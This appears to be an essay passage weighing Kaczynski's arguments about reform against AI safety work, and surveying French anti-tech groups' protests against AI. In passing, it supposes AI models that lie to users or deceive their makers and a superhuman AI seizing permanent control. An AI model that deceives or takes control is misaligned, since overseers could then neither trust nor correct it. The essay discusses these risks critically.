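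Kaczynski considers the objection that imprecise predictions might be enough to steer a society. He compares society to a car rolling down a rough hillside, whose driver may still avoid the worst places even if he can predict only roughly what the next turn of the wheel will do. He replies that a society has no such driver, because its members disagree about where to go and its leaders have much less power than they seem to. President Truman, for example, complained that he spent most of his time persuading people to do what they ought to have done without persuasion. Kaczynski argues that even if a few leaders did agree on a direction, competition would keep producing organisations that pursued their own advantage instead.

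This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to steer society towards an ideal, but AI safety has the narrower aim of avoiding disaster, and people who disagree about ideals can often agree on that. Kaczynski also concedes that fairly reliable short-term control is possible where there is plenty of evidence, as when economists use interest rates to influence inflation. Some safety work meets this condition, because engineers can run a model thousands of times and count how often it lies. Preventing a superhuman AI from taking permanent control does not meet it, because there are no past cases to learn from.

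Kaczynski quotes the sociologist Norbert Elias as an authority on the unplanned nature of historical change, but admits in a note that Elias expected growing knowledge to give societies more scope for planned intervention. Kaczynski dismisses this as speculation, though the worldwide campaign that eradicated smallpox is at least some evidence for Elias's view.

In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen finds a tension between Kaczynski's premise that no society can predict its own development for long and his confident prediction that technological society will end either in human extinction or in a comfortable captivity like that of *Brave New World*. Kaczynski partly answers this by pointing out that people can usually predict that something won't work more confidently than that it will. This supports his argument that AI safety will fail, but not his claim that only two futures are possible.

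### Premise 2: agreements do not last

The leading AI developers might agree to slow down even if nobody can steer a whole society. Kaczynski's first answer to such proposals is that the great powers have failed to abolish war or nuclear weapons, or to agree on limits to carbon dioxide emissions. He then gives three reasons why the world would still be unstable even if it were unified, whether by one competitor defeating all the others or by all of them signing a binding agreement.

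First, the system would remain complex and tightly coupled, and so prone to breakdowns. Engineers can make a chemical plant safer by building barriers between its parts. Doing the same for the world would require regulating every country's political and economic development in detail, which Kaczynski thinks premise 1 rules out.

Second, the members of a winning alliance would turn on each other, because they had put their quarrels aside to face a common rival and no longer had one. Kaczynski's examples include the Roman Republic, which fell into internal conflict after its major wars paused around 130 BC, and the American states, which began to raise tariffs against each other after they won independence from Britain.

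Third, new competitors would keep appearing, and selection would favour those best at escaping notice or suppression. He mentions drug cartels and terrorist networks but expects more trouble from lawful groups such as corporations. He also says a government's own bureaucracy or army can become an independent power. He thinks such groups would probably prevent the peace from taking hold in the first place.

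The American example counts partly against him, because it shows that allies can quarrel after losing an enemy without destroying each other. Within a few years of independence, the quarrelling states drafted a constitution that stopped them from taxing each other's goods, and the union has lasted more than two centuries, despite a civil war.

The record of arms control and other bans is a more direct test. Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause*, an essay from the French branch of PauseAI, lists agreements that restrained a dangerous technology. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that Kaczynski himself acknowledged as a success, bound 197 countries, and emissions of the banned chemicals have fallen by more than 99 per cent since 1986. The biological weapons convention has 185 member states, and the chemical weapons convention has 193. The United Nations only issued a declaration against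 human cloning, yet about 60 countries have banned it wholly or partly, and there is no confirmed case of anyone having done it.

These successes are uneven. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, but only nine countries have them more than 80 years after the first explosion. Kaczynski's description of Atoms for Peace as a "fiasco" would suggest a worse result. Restraint seems to have worked best where countries gave up little, as with cloning, or where industry had substitutes, as with ozone-depleting chemicals. AI developers would have to give up far more, because they expect advanced AI to bring enormous profits or military power.

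On the other hand, AI depends on equipment that very few companies can make. Pause IA notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, only the Taiwanese company TSMC can manufacture those chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best ones for AI. Governments could track the chips much as they track nuclear materials. Tracking them would address Kaczynski's third reason, because a new competitor would need the chips too.

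The essay is less convincing where it suggests that a pause in the United States alone might be enough because China and everyone else are far behind. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best freely downloadable model, which is Chinese, about three months behind the best closed ones.

The AI agreements of autumn 2026 fall far short of a pause. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), covers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord requires six companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

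In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States and China did not sign. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026), but countries have not yet agreed to one.

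None of these requires anyone to refrain from building a powerful model. They fit the modest version of Kaczynski's theory, in which competitors accept precautions that require little sacrifice, but they are too new and too undemanding to show whether competitors would keep an agreement that required more. The weapons treaties are better evidence, and they suggest that premise 2 is too strong as a general rule but a reasonable worry about AI.

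Kaczynski was asking whether peace could be permanent, but an agreement may not need to last forever. If alignment researchers needed 20 years to solve their problem, a treaty that collapsed after 30 would have served its purpose. He would presumably answer that the owners of well-aligned AI systems would then go back to competing with each other.

### Premise 3: repair removes the reasons to rebel

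In *The System's Neatest Trick*, an essay collected in *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski argues that everyone in modern society lives under a dense network of rules and at the mercy of large organisations. The resulting frustration gives people an impulse to rebel, but many don't understand its source and instead adopt a ready-made list of grievances, such as racism, poverty and sweatshops. Kaczynski writes that impulses that might have become revolutionary then end up serving "modest reforms". As the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi (2023) summarises it, activists strengthen the system while mistakenly believing they oppose it.

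Kaczynski calls this a trick but doesn't claim that anyone designed it. If the "System" had planned it consciously, he says, one would have to admire its elegance. In his account, the activists are dupes who mean well, and nobody has to deceive them on purpose.

Kaczynski makes a similar charge in the preface to *Anti-Tech Revolution* against people who fight particular technological evils. He argues that any victory will be temporary while the technological system exists, and that their campaigns draw attention away from the system as the source of these evils.

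This argument can also be applied to AI. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, and angry parents turn against chatbots in general. If a safety team fixes the fault, the teenagers are better off, but the company also keeps its customers and the parents' anger fades. Moen notes that Kaczynski also told revolutionaries to treat the system's failures and crises as opportunities. From Kaczynski's point of view, then, someone who prevents an AI crisis takes an opportunity away.

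This premise is compatible with the first two if safety work prevents small, visible harms but not large, unfamiliar ones. Otherwise, it is hard to see how safety work that fails could make AI acceptable. We would expect this pattern if companies fix the failures that drive away customers and neglect those that would destroy everyone alike. Safety work would then give people confidence in AI without removing the worst danger. This version of the argument could worry even people who don't want to end modern technology.

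One objection is that safety researchers warn the public about AI as well as fixing its problems. A scientist who warns that AI could kill everyone gives people a reason to reject it that they would not get from using a polite and reliable chatbot. Pause IA cites polls in which nearly 70 per cent of the public support a pause in AI development, and says that people worry about AI mainly because of safety.

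An admirer of Kaczynski could use the same essay to reply. Pause IA says that campaigning for a pause also brings technical safety work more money and jobs, and makes it look like the reasonable option. The group welcomes this side benefit because it wants safety work to succeed, but Kaczynski would see it as a nearly perfect example of rebellious energy ending in modest reform.

The premise also assumes that people would reject a technology if nobody repaired it, and the evidence supports him much less on this point. Cars were far more dangerous per mile in their early decades than they are today, yet people bought more of them every decade. Road crashes still kill more than a million people a year without producing a movement to abolish cars. People harmed by a useful technology tend to demand a better version of it. If the same is true of AI, a safety researcher who resigned to hasten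 its rejection would leave people exposed to harm without bringing about a revolution.

### Premise 4: a working AI still ends freedom

Kaczynski argued that freedom requires the "power process", in which people work to meet a real need, such as food or safety, and succeed. If machines met every real need, people would have only "surrogate activities", which they take up to feel fulfilled. In paragraph 174 of his 1995 manifesto, he wrote that people living this way might be happy but "most certainly will not be free".

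He expected them to get there by steps that each looked sensible. His example was a genetic technique that eliminates a hereditary disease. Few people would refuse it, but after enough such improvements a human being would be an engineered product. The equivalent for AI might begin with a system that diagnoses illness better than a doctor and end with systems that make every important decision better than people could.

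A well-meaning AI could presumably leave people a choice, for example by setting aside wilderness for those who wanted to live by hunting. Kaczynski answered a version of this proposal in the manifesto. He acknowledged that the law already allowed people to live in the wild, but said that an opportunity loses its value when society provides it, because society "still has them on a leash".

Moen objects that this standard counts both what technology changes and what it leaves alone against it. He finds the same imbalance throughout Kaczynski's ethics. Kaczynski says that people without technology can accept the risk of disease stoically, but doesn't consider that office workers could be stoic too. He worries about our dependence on power stations but not about a farmer's dependence on rain, and about oppression by bureaucracies but not by tribes. Kaczynski's only justification is that natural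 misfortunes are nobody's fault, whereas modern ones are imposed. Moen replies that this may help us assign blame but doesn't show which life is better. He thinks Kaczynski's conclusions depend on a double standard that Kaczynski never defends.

A defender could make a stronger case than Kaczynski did. Some political philosophers hold that a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could interfere at any moment, while a traveller trapped by snow is only unlucky. On this view, people who lived at the mercy of a benevolent AI would have lost some freedom even if it never used its power against them. That would justify treating imposed dangers differently from natural ones, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the power of chiefs and husbands in societies without machines, or ranking freedom so far above health that losing modern medicine hardly counts.

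Some proposals for making technology safe give premise 4 some support. Moen finds the recommendations of Bostrom and the ethicist Julian Savulescu much more promising than a revolution. These recommendations include research on extinction risks and stronger international institutions. But Savulescu also defends more surveillance and "moral enhancement", which means making people more cooperative and empathetic through social and, if feasible, biological methods. Kaczynski feared that people would have to undergo this kind of engineering to fit a technological society.

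### Singularity University and the sincere techies

Kaczynski's comments on Singularity University are the best guide to how he would have judged people in AI safety. He wrote that it in practice promoted the interests of technology-oriented businessmen, and cited a newspaper report that it focused on introducing entrepreneurs to promising technologies. He thought talk of "improving society" worked as propaganda because it reduced public resistance to radical innovation, and he doubted that most technophiles fully believed it.

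But Kaczynski made an exception for the techies, who he thought were "entirely sincere" in hoping that such organisations would help them "shape the advances" of technology.

He therefore already distinguishes dupes from servants of the system in his book, though he doesn't use those words. A technophile who repeats the promises without believing them is close to a servant, and a techie who believes them is a dupe, but both do the same work for the same businesses.

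Kaczynski writes in a note that many techies stand to profit from their beliefs, but that people can sincerely hold a religious belief while profiting from it. By the same reasoning, an alignment researcher's large salary would not show that they were insincere.

A dupe helps something they fear, and the techies, unlike safety researchers, are optimists. Kaczynski reduces this difference by suggesting that the techies' confidence hides anxiety about the future of technological society. Safety researchers admit to that anxiety openly, so if his other premises are true, they fit the description of a dupe better than the techies do.

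He also thought that sincere reformers, including the climate writer Naomi Klein, cling to any scheme that promises to preserve a highly organised society because their whole view of the world depends on it. This may be true of some people in AI safety, but it can't show that their schemes will fail, since people with a strong emotional need for a scheme to work can still design it well.

### Four cases

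An alignment researcher at an AI company might find a way to stop models from deceiving their users. Hospitals and banks that had distrusted the company's models would then buy them, and the revenue would pay for a larger and more dangerous model. Premise 3 applies most clearly to this kind of case, and Kaczynski's argument implies that the researcher, if sincere, is a dupe.

Kaczynski's theory also weakens the accusation. If competition determines what happens regardless of what individuals do, then without the researcher, the company would soon have hired somebody else or a rival would have found the method. The researcher can't be both powerless to change the outcome and an important reason that the system survives. Kaczynski could say that safety researchers matter as a group even if none matters alone, but then a group might also matter enough to make AI safer.

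An outside evaluator is harder to classify, because the evaluator's effect depends on what happens when a model fails a test. If the company releases the model anyway, the evaluator has mostly provided reassurance, since the company can advertise the tests that its models pass. The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord could do the same if nobody has to act on their findings. If a regulator can block a release because of the evaluation, the evaluator has restrained at least one part of the technological system. Kaczynski would still call this reform and expect companies to find ways around it.

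Premise 4 gives no reason to criticise someone who campaigns for a permanent ban on the most powerful AI, because that person wants nobody to build such a system even if it would work. Kaczynski's objections would rest on the other premises. He would expect the ban to fail eventually, and would complain that it left the rest of the technological system in place. Enforcing the ban would also require a permanent organisation to track chips and inspect data centres across the world. By helping to create that organisation, the campaigner would strengthen one part of the system to restrain another.

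Even so, while it lasted, a ban would deprive companies and states of what may be their most powerful new tool. This campaigner does more for an anti-tech revolution than anyone else considered here, without ever having accepted its goal, and would in effect be an ally. Kaczynski's rule for working with radical environmentalists would allow his followers to cooperate with the campaigner for tactical advantage.

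The last case is a perfectly aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that does exactly what they intend. Kaczynski considered something close to this in an appendix to *Anti-Tech Revolution*, where he imagined a supercomputer "hardwired" with a fixed system of values and given absolute power. He called the idea science fiction and asked who would choose the values and how they would put the machine in charge. He also argued that no set of values would work, because precise rules would sometimes force the machine into decisions that practically everyone found unreasonable, while vague rules would let it justify almost anything, as when American judges apply the same "balancing test" to the same case and reach opposite conclusions.

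The dilemma about rules is weaker than it looks. Vague principles give a bad judge room to do harm, but they also let a good judge avoid absurd results, and a perfectly aligned AI would by definition be a good judge. Kaczynski's question about who chooses the values is harder to answer, because an AI that did exactly what one government intended would be perfectly aligned with that government but disastrous for the government's opponents.

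Kaczynski also insisted that the arguments behind premise 1 don't depend on the limits of human intelligence, because no machine could fully predict a society of which it was a part. But a superintelligence might not need full prediction to prevent rivals from arming themselves and stop dangerous research early, just as a gardener can keep a bed clear without predicting where each weed will come up. If it could do this, premises 1 and 2 would no longer apply, and the crisis in premise 3 would not occur. Kaczynski's case would then depend entirely on the claim that such a world wouldn't be worth having.

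### What would be lost

Moen reports that Bostrom and Savulescu believe technology could give people longer, richer and more enjoyable lives, with better protection from violence and disease. They want to reduce the risk of extinction partly because extinction would deprive humanity of this future. Kaczynski thought people would lose their freedom even if this future arrived, so he saw little in it worth protecting.

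If safety research raised the chance of advanced AI working as intended from 50 to 90 per cent, safety researchers would consider it an enormous achievement, because the chance of failure would fall by four-fifths. Someone who fully accepted premise 4 would think the research had only replaced one way of losing everything important with another. They might even consider it a step backwards, because people whom machines kept safe and comfortable would have less reason to rebel.

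The two sides also disagree about how bad the alternative would be. An anti-tech revolution would take away the farming and medicine that billions of people depend on, and most safety researchers would consider that a catastrophe in itself. Moen compares Kaczynski's attitude to that of a concentration camp prisoner, who may reasonably attempt a dangerous escape with little hope of success because everything good is outside.

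This comparison may explain why Kaczynski could recommend a revolution even though, as Jacobi noticed, his own view of planning implies that it is unlikely to succeed. Moen points out that the revolution would also depend on revolutionaries using advanced technology to win and then giving it up. If agreements to give up power don't last, that part of the plan is at least as likely to fail as a treaty on AI.

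## Legal anti-tech organisations and their campaigns against AI

In the preface to *Anti-Tech Revolution*, excerpted in the reading notes *Livre sur le mouvement anti-tech*, Kaczynski complained that for many people anti-tech books are "merely a kind of therapy". A book eases their discomfort with technology, and when the effect wears off they pick up another. He wanted them to start planning a revolution. A few small organisations now say they are doing this, publicly and without violence, and AI has become one of their main targets.

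### The organisations

Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR) began in France in 2022, and most of its members are in Europe. It wants to destroy the technological system and return to pre-industrial technology, and it takes much of its theory from Kaczynski. The Lowy Institute reports that the group now calls itself Anti-Tech Revolution, which has the same initials. The change is probably recent, because both its allies and its opponents in France still used the old name in December 2025.

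Much of ATR's activity is undramatic. Its entry in Low-tech Lab's directory of low-tech projects, *Anti-Tech Resistance*, lists talks, film evenings, courses in the criticism of technology, and outings to learn low-tech and farming skills. People who expected to live without industry would need such skills, but the outings could also attract people who only want to grow vegetables.

Wilderness Front has the same aim as ATR and publishes in English, largely on social media. It describes itself as "a strictly legal group" that doesn't support any illegal action. In a post about AI, it credits Kaczynski with predicting three decades ago that people would surrender their freedom to AI for practical reasons, and adds that "comfort is the killer of freedom". It is describing a danger from AI that works well and that people like.

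The Assemblée Générale Anti-Industrielle Parisienne, a Paris assembly whose members include students, demands a halt to industrial development. This could mean either building nothing new or dismantling what exists, so it is less clear that the assembly wants an anti-tech revolution. But its vocabulary is very close to ATR's. Both groups write about "mad technocrats" and call on readers to organise a "riposte".

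These groups are not equally lawful. ATR has blocked a conference and the Paris assembly has blocked a university building, and such actions can break the law even when nobody gets hurt. "Non-violent" is therefore a safer description of both than "legal", which is how the Lowy Institute describes ATR's means. ATR also expects its revolution to cause a cascading failure, in which the loss of some industrial technologies brings down others that depend on them. It is hard to see how talks and blockades alone could achieve this. ATR calls itself an above-ground movement, meaning that it works openly, but this describes only its present conduct and leaves unclear who would carry out the last stage.

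### A single objective

Kaczynski wrote in his 1995 manifesto that destroying the industrial system had to be revolutionaries' only goal until they had achieved it. He argued that other goals would take attention and energy away from this one and, more importantly, would tempt revolutionaries to keep technology in order to reach them.

His example was social justice. He thought it would not come about spontaneously, so somebody would have to enforce it. Enforcing it over a large territory requires central organisation, which requires fast transport and communication. Those require factories, power stations and schools. A movement that began by wanting to end technology and establish justice would therefore finish by running the technological system for the sake of justice.

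In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, he turned this into a rule that any movement that wants to change a society should choose a single clear, simple and concrete objective whose results nobody could reverse. He also advised movements to keep out unsuitable people, because radical causes attract many sincere recruits who care more about other issues. ATR published its own article on these rules in 2023. The group says it must refuse to place itself on the left or the right so that it can concentrate on the technological system.

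The rule also explains why these groups won't settle for slower technology. If a treaty halved the speed of AI development, whatever would have happened in ten years would happen in twenty. The extra decade would greatly help people who need time to solve a technical problem, but it would only delay the outcome these groups oppose. A slowdown is also easy to reverse, since a government that stops a training run can let it start again the next week. And because "slower" sets no definite goal, a movement could never tell whether it had won.

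The rule is sensible, since campaigns with a narrow demand, such as votes for women, have often done better than those with a long list. But a narrow demand helps partly because people who agree about little else can support it. ATR's single demand is broad, because anyone who joins has to accept the end of modern medicine, farming and transport all at once. PauseAI follows the first half of Kaczynski's rule at least as well as his admirers do, because a halt to the most powerful AI systems is also one clear, concrete objective, but such a halt could be reversed.

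### Whether they could support a pause

Wilderness Front has come close to saying whether anti-tech revolutionaries could campaign for a pause on AI. In a reply to people who call it hypocritical to spread anti-tech ideas online, it wrote that the "sole long-term goal" was to destroy technological society, "not reforming it or slowing its advancement". A pause on AI slows technology's advancement, so it can't be the goal. But Wilderness Front wrote in the same sentence that revolutionaries must use "all available means" to reach their goal, including technological ones. If those means include Instagram, they presumably include a pause campaign too.

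The rule therefore allows supporting a pause as a step towards something else. How useful that step would be depends mostly on how AI affects the technological system. If AI gives governments cheap surveillance and armies that never disobey, a revolution will become harder every year, and a pause would keep the possibility open. If AI makes the system more fragile, a strict revolutionary might prefer to let development continue until the system breaks down. Kaczynski thought that the longer the system lasts, the less of nature will be left to save, which also counts against anything that prolongs it.

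Extinction changes this calculation because no revolutionary can use a crisis that kills everyone, and a disaster that also destroyed most other life would leave no wild nature to restore. Someone who believed the most serious warnings about AI would have to put stopping it ahead of any other anti-tech campaign, even if that meant protesting alongside people who support other technologies, such as electric cars. ATR repeats those warnings but hasn't publicly drawn this conclusion.

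ATR has spent a good part of its energy since late 2024 trying to obstruct AI, which suggests that it doesn't want AI development to continue just so that it causes a crisis.

### Rennes, November 2024

European Cyber Week is a cybersecurity and defence event in Rennes, the Breton city where ATR began. On 20 November 2024, during that year's event, ATR announced that it had forced the cancellation of a talk on AI despite heavy security. ATR's targets included the army and the companies Thales and Orange.

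Anti-Tech Resistance gave its reasons in a press release, *European Cyber Week* (2024). The group complained that France planned to invest €2 billion in AI for defence between 2024 and 2030 without consulting the public. About €300 million a year would go to a defence ministry agency whose technical centre would be in Rennes.

In most of the release, ATR accused the organisers of breaking their own promises. They had promised to protect French sovereignty, but the state was letting Microsoft spend more than €4 billion on data centres in France, and American companies owned a growing share of the undersea cables that carry the world's data. They had also promised security, but digital technology had exposed individuals, small firms and town halls to new kinds of crime. ATR feared that the French state would one day use AI against its own population, citing Lavender, a system that the Israeli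 army used in Gaza. It also wrote that two chip makers in Isère, in the French Alps, pollute 29,000 cubic metres of water a day, about 12 Olympic swimming pools.

Very few of these arguments depend on wanting to end technology. French-owned cables and data centres would address the complaint about sovereignty, and better treatment plants would at least reduce the one about water. Some of the evidence is also weak. ATR cites studies predicting that AI could replace or profoundly change 70 per cent of jobs, but that figure does not separate jobs lost from jobs changed. It also quotes a 2022 Interpol report about organised crime and terrorism, but the passage is about the harm done by digital technology in general.

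ATR presumably chose arguments to persuade people in Rennes who didn't share its goal, and it ended by inviting anyone who cares about nature, democracy and freedom to join the resistance. Its single-objective rule therefore limits what it works for, but not the grievances it uses to win support.

ATR asked what would happen when terrorist groups got hold of extremely powerful AI systems, a concern AI safety researchers share. Those researchers usually conclude that companies should test their models for dangerous abilities and guard them carefully, whereas ATR concluded that nobody should deploy such systems.

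### The Paris summit, February 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris. It was the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023 with a meeting about AI safety. The French government widened the agenda to include investment and AI "in the public interest".

On the morning of 7 February, students from the Paris assembly blocked a building of the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences. The assembly explained in *Des membres de l’AGAIP bloquent l’EHESS en réponse au Sommet pour l’Action* (2025) that it wanted to stop classes celebrating technological development and start a debate with the students. It also called a rally outside the Grand Palais for 9 February. The assembly probably chose the school to reach its students, since a social science school is an odd place to obstruct AI.

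The students reasonably complained that President Macron had asked everyone to use less energy in 2022 to avoid rationing, yet his government was now offering 35 sites, covering about 1,200 hectares, for data centres. They also asked whether France was heading for a future in which most people return to the Stone Age while a "cybernetic and transhumanist elite" rules the world. This warning is odd because the students themselves want to stop industrial development, and it suggests that they object more to rule by an elite than to life without modern technology.

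Their comments on governance bear more directly on AI safety. They called the summit's participants "techno-fanatics", a term they applied to researchers and non-profit organisations as well as heads of state and technology bosses. They said they were "no longer dupes" and dismissed talk of worldwide AI governance as part of a long-running smokescreen that justifies rushing ahead with technology. As evidence, they pointed out that the organisers had invited Donald Trump and Elon Musk, whom they described as openly hostile to regulation.

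The word "smokescreen" implies that the participants were helping to conceal something, so it is closer to calling them servants of the system than dupes. But the students did not distinguish between a minister looking for investment and a researcher who had come to argue for safety rules. They may not have known that such researchers were there, or may not have cared.

The assembly was friendlier to critics outside the summit. In the same release it quoted Hiatus, a new coalition of French organisations, which had written in Le Monde that AI speeds up ecological disaster, reinforces injustice and concentrates power. The students presented this as a sign that condemnation of AI was growing, and did not criticise Hiatus for wanting too little.

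### The disruption of Éric Sadin's counter-summit

ATR organised a counter-summit of its own and reported a full house on 9 February. The next day, its members interrupted somebody else's.

Éric Sadin, a French writer who has published about ten books on digital technology, organised an afternoon of testimony at the Théâtre de la Concorde with Éric Barbier, a newspaper journalist who handles generative AI for his union. According to the announcement in Nouvel Hay (2025), about twenty speakers were to describe what AI was already doing to their daily work, among them teachers, translators, dubbing artists, actors and makers of animated films. Anne Hidalgo, then the mayor of Paris, was also expected.

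ATR said it objected to Hidalgo, whom it accused of being a technocrat who favoured AI. She cancelled her talk. The translators and dubbing artists had done nothing to offend ATR, which had itself used job losses as an argument in a press release in Rennes three months earlier.

The disruption therefore suggests that ATR objects to critics who give pro-AI politicians a platform at protests, but it is poor evidence that ATR despises every critic who wants less than a revolution. A politician who promotes AI at her own events is an ordinary opponent. If she appears at a protest against AI, she can present herself as sharing the protesters' worries, and people may go home believing that someone in power will address those worries. Kaczynski called this the system's neatest trick. ATR in effect accused Hidalgo of serving the system and Sadin of giving her a stage.

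Rivalry may also have played a part. The two counter-summits took place within a few days of each other and competed for the same journalists and much the same public. ATR calls itself the only movement thinking seriously about resistance, so it had something to gain from showing that the better-known event was compromised, and it did get press coverage as a result.

A safety researcher who works at an AI company would have more in common with Hidalgo than with the dubbing artists. The company promotes AI, and the researcher's presence there suggests that it takes the worries seriously. ATR would probably treat such a person at a protest much as it treated Hidalgo, though I am extrapolating from one incident.

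### ChangeNow and later campaigns

ATR explained its objection to reform more fully on 26 April 2025, when it disrupted ChangeNow, a Paris summit for companies and campaigners with solutions to environmental problems. This time it was attacking the event's main purpose rather than an unwelcome guest. It accused the summit of greenwashing and of offering false, reformist solutions that would not slow environmental destruction.

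The action wasn't specifically about AI, but the same complaint is easy to apply to AI safety. If a solar farm is a false solution because it lets industry continue, so is a well-tested chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because a solar company sells its solution, while an outside evaluator may publish results that hurt the chatbot's sales.

In September 2025, ATR joined Bloquons Tout ("Block Everything"), a wave of French protests and blockades, and took part in further blockades on 18 September. Most people in that movement were angry about budget cuts and the government. In November, ATR demonstrated in London against the British government's plans for a digital identity system. The next day it held a conference there, where it argued that technology traps people in an inhuman environment.

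Joining a protest about budgets did not breach the rule against other causes if ATR joined to find an audience. Its slogan at the time, which urged protesters to go beyond the existing framework or "die slowly", suggests that it also hoped to change what the movement wanted. Kaczynski's rule for working with radical environmentalists allows this. If ATR ever joined a PauseAI march, PauseAI could expect it to try the same thing.

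### What they have said about AI safety

In the Rennes press release, Anti-Tech Resistance wrote that "eminent scientists", whom it didn't name, consider AI the main existential threat to the human species and to life. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 and began warning about the technology, would be an obvious candidate, but the release doesn't mention him or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Neither this release nor the Paris assembly's mentions alignment, PauseAI or Pause IA.

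ATR's sentence is also stronger than the best-known scientific warning. In 2023, Hinton and hundreds of others signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't rank AI above those dangers, and their warning was about people, not all life. Some researchers do consider AI the greatest danger to humanity, so ATR was exaggerating a real opinion.

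ATR cites the scientists' authority to help establish that AI is dangerous, but it takes no interest in their proposals, which are usually for more research and stronger regulation. In doing so, it neither endorses nor attacks AI safety.

The lack of comment is weak evidence of what these groups think. A press release about a defence conference wouldn't normally discuss alignment, and ATR may meet far more climate campaigners than safety researchers in Rennes. Judging by its theory of reform, ATR would probably call alignment research useless or harmful, but such predictions can be wrong. The Paris assembly's theory suggested it would be hostile to Hiatus, yet it quoted Hiatus with approval.

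### Pièces et main d'œuvre

Pièces et main d'œuvre, a collective from Grenoble, was campaigning against nanotechnology long before ATR existed. In its foreword to *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle*, it argues that the endless public discussion of AI's drawbacks and benefits serves to impose the technology on people as an accomplished fact. In its view, people debate how to regulate AI or adapt to it, and attach hopeful adjectives such as "green", "inclusive" and "ethical", until nobody asks whether to have it at all. The collective expects AI to make people stupid, just as cars and sofas make them unfit.

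The foreword introduces an essay by one of the collective's readers, a physicist who teaches in a secondary school. The opinions on AI safety are the reader's own and go much further than ATR has. The physicist describes calls for a moratorium as a familiar diversion, and asks how delaying AI by one, five or ten years would solve any of the problems it poses.

Whether a ten-year delay would help depends on the problem. The reader's main concern is that people who let machines think for them will lose the ability to think, as drivers who always follow satellite navigation stop choosing their own route. A delay would do little about that. It could do a lot about a model that deceives its makers, because engineers might learn to detect the deception in the meantime. The reader doesn't consider this kind of problem. It rejects the idea of a machine takeover and argues that people will give up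 their independence cheerfully and voluntarily.

The essay in the reader also claims that some people scream about a singularity in which AI exterminates humanity so that everything short of this will look harmless or even attractive by comparison. It calls this an old technique of manipulation through fear, and raises the possibility that the fanatics and the supposed moderates have tacitly divided up the work. On this view, the people who warn of extinction serve the system knowingly, not as dupes.

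Pause IA reports that worries about safety are the main source of public support for a pause. This counts against the theory that frightening people about extinction makes AI more acceptable, since we would then expect the most frightened people to be the keenest users. Some companies may well benefit from the impression that their products are almost unimaginably powerful, but that doesn't show that the scientists who issue the warnings intend this, and the reader offers no evidence that they do.

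ATR repeats these warnings as expert testimony against AI, while the physicist treats them as advertising for it. They may also differ over politics. The physicist insists that no law of nature or history makes AI inevitable and that society has a real choice, whereas Kaczynski thought competition would decide the matter whatever people chose. If the physicist is right, voters could refuse AI without a revolution.

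Pièces et main d'œuvre has not published a clear verdict on ATR, but it has given advice that ATR ignored. Its *Avant-propos à Notre Bibliothèque Verte* argued that opponents of industry most urgently needed a name that didn't begin with "anti-", and that the public knew only that they were against everything. ATR's reported new name replaces "resistance" with "revolution" but keeps "anti-".

### The charge that ATR is reactionary

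ATR's loudest critics in France are on the left, and many of them also oppose AI. Extinction Rebellion France says in working notes on reactionary ecology that ATR rejects progressive struggles, including feminism, anti-racism and LGBT rights. In the title of a joint statement published in June 2025, anti-fascist and environmental groups called ATR neither left nor right, but thoroughly reactionary.

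The quarrel became nastier in Lille on 16 December 2025, when the local groups L'Offensive and OnEstLaTech, together with anti-fascists, Extinction Rebellion and the environmental movement Les Soulèvements de la Terre, warned that ATR activists had arrived in the city. They accused ATR of ignoring class, race, sex and disability in the name of fighting technology, and of offering only a return to 18th-century tools. They described ATR as ecology's repressed fascism taking shape, and called for "no pity".

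They themselves saw the owners of technology as the problem. They wanted to seize the machines, plan production democratically and use automation so that everyone could work less. For AI, this would mean taking the data centres away from Microsoft and keeping them running.

Pièces et main d'œuvre hosts a reply, *Lille : l’« Offensive » des techies néo-bolcheviques*, by a writer who calls the collective "our friends". The reply mocks ATR as a vanguard party whose central committee sends missionaries to every town. It calls Kaczynski's killings stupid and repugnant but recommends his manifesto. The writer had met ATR's envoy in Lille over coffee and found a friendly, long-haired science teacher who lived in a van and wanted to stop the spread of AI. The reply uses this meeting to ridicule the idea that ATR is a fascist threat.

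Its main argument is that complex machinery creates rulers no matter who owns it, because somebody has to design and direct the machine while others carry out instructions. Even Friedrich Engels admitted in 1872 that automatic machinery was tyrannical. This is a problem for the plan to seize AI, since a worker-owned data centre would still need specialists whose decisions most of the workers couldn't check. Ownership still makes a difference, though, because citizens can vote out the directors of a public agency but not those of Microsoft.

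In response to the charge that ATR neglects other struggles, the writer asks what equality and justice are worth in a suffocating world. He or she then alleges that the founders of the Lille groups are themselves technology entrepreneurs with offices in the city's digital business district. The writer thus portrays ATR's critics on the left as "techies" who in effect serve the system.

The rule of a single objective requires a group not to campaign for feminism, but it doesn't require the group to oppose it. Still, the critics have some reason for suspicion. In his manifesto, Kaczynski told anti-tech movements to avoid all collaboration with leftists, which goes well beyond neutrality. An anti-tech revolution would also fall hardest on people who need insulin or a ventilator, and on women giving birth without modern medicine. The reply quotes the French communist leader Georges Marchais,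 who made a similar point in 1980 about infant mortality and epidemics, but only to show how old the attack is. It then discusses the meaning of the word "reactionary".

Pièces et main d'œuvre also disputes that word. *Rejoignez-nous sur BAO !*, written after Trump won re-election with the support of Musk and other technology bosses, sets out to expose what it calls the reaction and counter-revolution of the industrialists. The collective argues that if progress means more machines, then Silicon Valley's billionaires are progressives, which it thinks should embarrass the left.

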